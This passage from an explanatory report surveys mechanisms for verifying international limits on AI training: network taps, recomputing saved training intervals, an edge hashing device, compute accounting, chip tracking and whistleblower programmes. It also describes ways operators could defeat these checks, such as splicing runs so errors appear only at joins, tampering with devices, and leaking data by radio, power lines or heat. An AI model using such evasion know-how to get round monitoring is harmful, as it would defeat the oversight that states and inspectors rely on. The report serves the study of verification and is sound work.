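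1. The inspector and the operator examine the taps together, then install them on the chips' links in tamper-evident cases.
2. The taps record random samples of the data and of the small programs that the chips run. Recording everything is impractical, because a tap on a link carrying 100 GB a second would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds.
3. On computers that both sides have secured, the inspector reruns some of the sampled programs to confirm that they do what the operator says.
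4. The inspector works out whether the samples fit the declared training code and nothing else. Baker and colleagues call this step "an unsolved problem".

Taps would capture the most data on the links between individual chips, but those links carry terabytes a second through proprietary parts that manufacturers would have to redesign. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less. Both are useless on encrypted links unless the operator shares the keys with computers it supervises.

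The inspector can also recompute parts of the training. The operator saves the model at intervals, and the inspector repeats the training between randomly chosen pairs of consecutive saves. Each extra check raises the chance of finding a false part of the record.

Suppose an inspector repeats 30 of a run's 1,000 intervals, using about 3% of the original computation. The inspector has a 96% chance of finding a false interval if 10% are false, but only a 3% chance if just one is. Baker and colleagues note that a false record could join pieces of different runs and show errors only at the joins. They recommend testing every interval with methods that need little computation, along with random starting weights and a random data order that the inspector can verify. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. Samples from a network tap would strengthen the check, because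 the declared run would have to reproduce data the inspector already holds.

### A design for the data centre's edge

The most detailed design from 2026, by Cankaya and colleagues, puts a device on every connection between the data centre and the outside and leaves the links between chips unchanged. The device overwrites the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry one either. It then computes hashes of the data, which are short codes that change if the data changes. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. When the inspector later picks a hash, the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which recomputes the work without showing the data to the inspector. The researchers calculate that 3,200 random checks of this kind would detect misreporting of 0.1%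 of records with 96% confidence, however much traffic there is.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters copy the light in the fibres, so each side can check what the other's equipment sends without being able to alter it.

The device makes it harder to get the results of secret training out of the data centre, but it doesn't stop the training itself. That limit on getting results out matters less to an operator who can use the new model inside the building. All data leaving the building would also have to pass through the device, so inspectors would have to watch for radio transmitters and for signals sent through power lines or heat. The researchers' software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at a data centre's edge carries 100 gigabits per second.

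### Secrets, tampering and hidden sites

A rival state's network tap inside a data centre could be used to steal a model or sabotage the cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use one simple, openly published design, take randomly chosen devices apart, and physically limit what each device can send. They propose doing recomputation in a separate facility, where the inspector controls the computers and the operator controls what leaves. Storing the prompts needed to recheck answers would also put users' privacy at risk.

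Inspectors worry that the operator will tamper with the devices, and the record of security hardware gives them reason to. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a highly certified Intel security component in 2020. They still prefer separate devices to features inside AI chips, because designers can put security first in separate devices and inspectors can replace them without replacing the chips.

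Taps only cover data centres that inspectors know about. At those sites, *compute accounting* can help: inspectors add up the verified work and check whether the chips had enough capacity left for a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this total can be misleading, because chips often repeat operations to save memory. A run declared as 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵.

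Baker and colleagues would look for hidden sites by tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction. This is a large task because Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, by one estimate they cite, and many existing chips have no tracking record. Spreading training over many small sites makes satellite images and inspections less useful, but chip tracking and whistleblower reports would still work.

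### How ready the mechanisms are

| Mechanism | Its authors' own estimate | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound limits (Anthropic, May 2025) | In use, but preliminary | Rates low enough to make theft very difficult |
| Recomputing answers (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues) | Strong protection at minimal extra cost, tested on models of up to 30 billion parameters | Rounding differences, which leave more room in larger services |
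| Compute accounting (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) | Medium feasibility, under a year | Work that chips repeat |
| Taps between chips or servers (Baker and colleagues) | Probably possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress | Suitable taps and a method of analysing the samples |
| Hashing device at the edge (Cankaya and colleagues) | A demonstration would take a small team a few months | Tests on hardware, and monitoring of the building |
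| Whistleblower programmes (Baker and colleagues) | Ready to implement | Effectiveness depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |

These estimates are not equally reliable, because Anthropic describes a control it already runs, while the edge device's developers estimate the cost of something nobody has built. A government that wanted to check a training rule next year would have to rely mainly on people. Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of staff a large project needs, which would leave fewer people able to report a violation.
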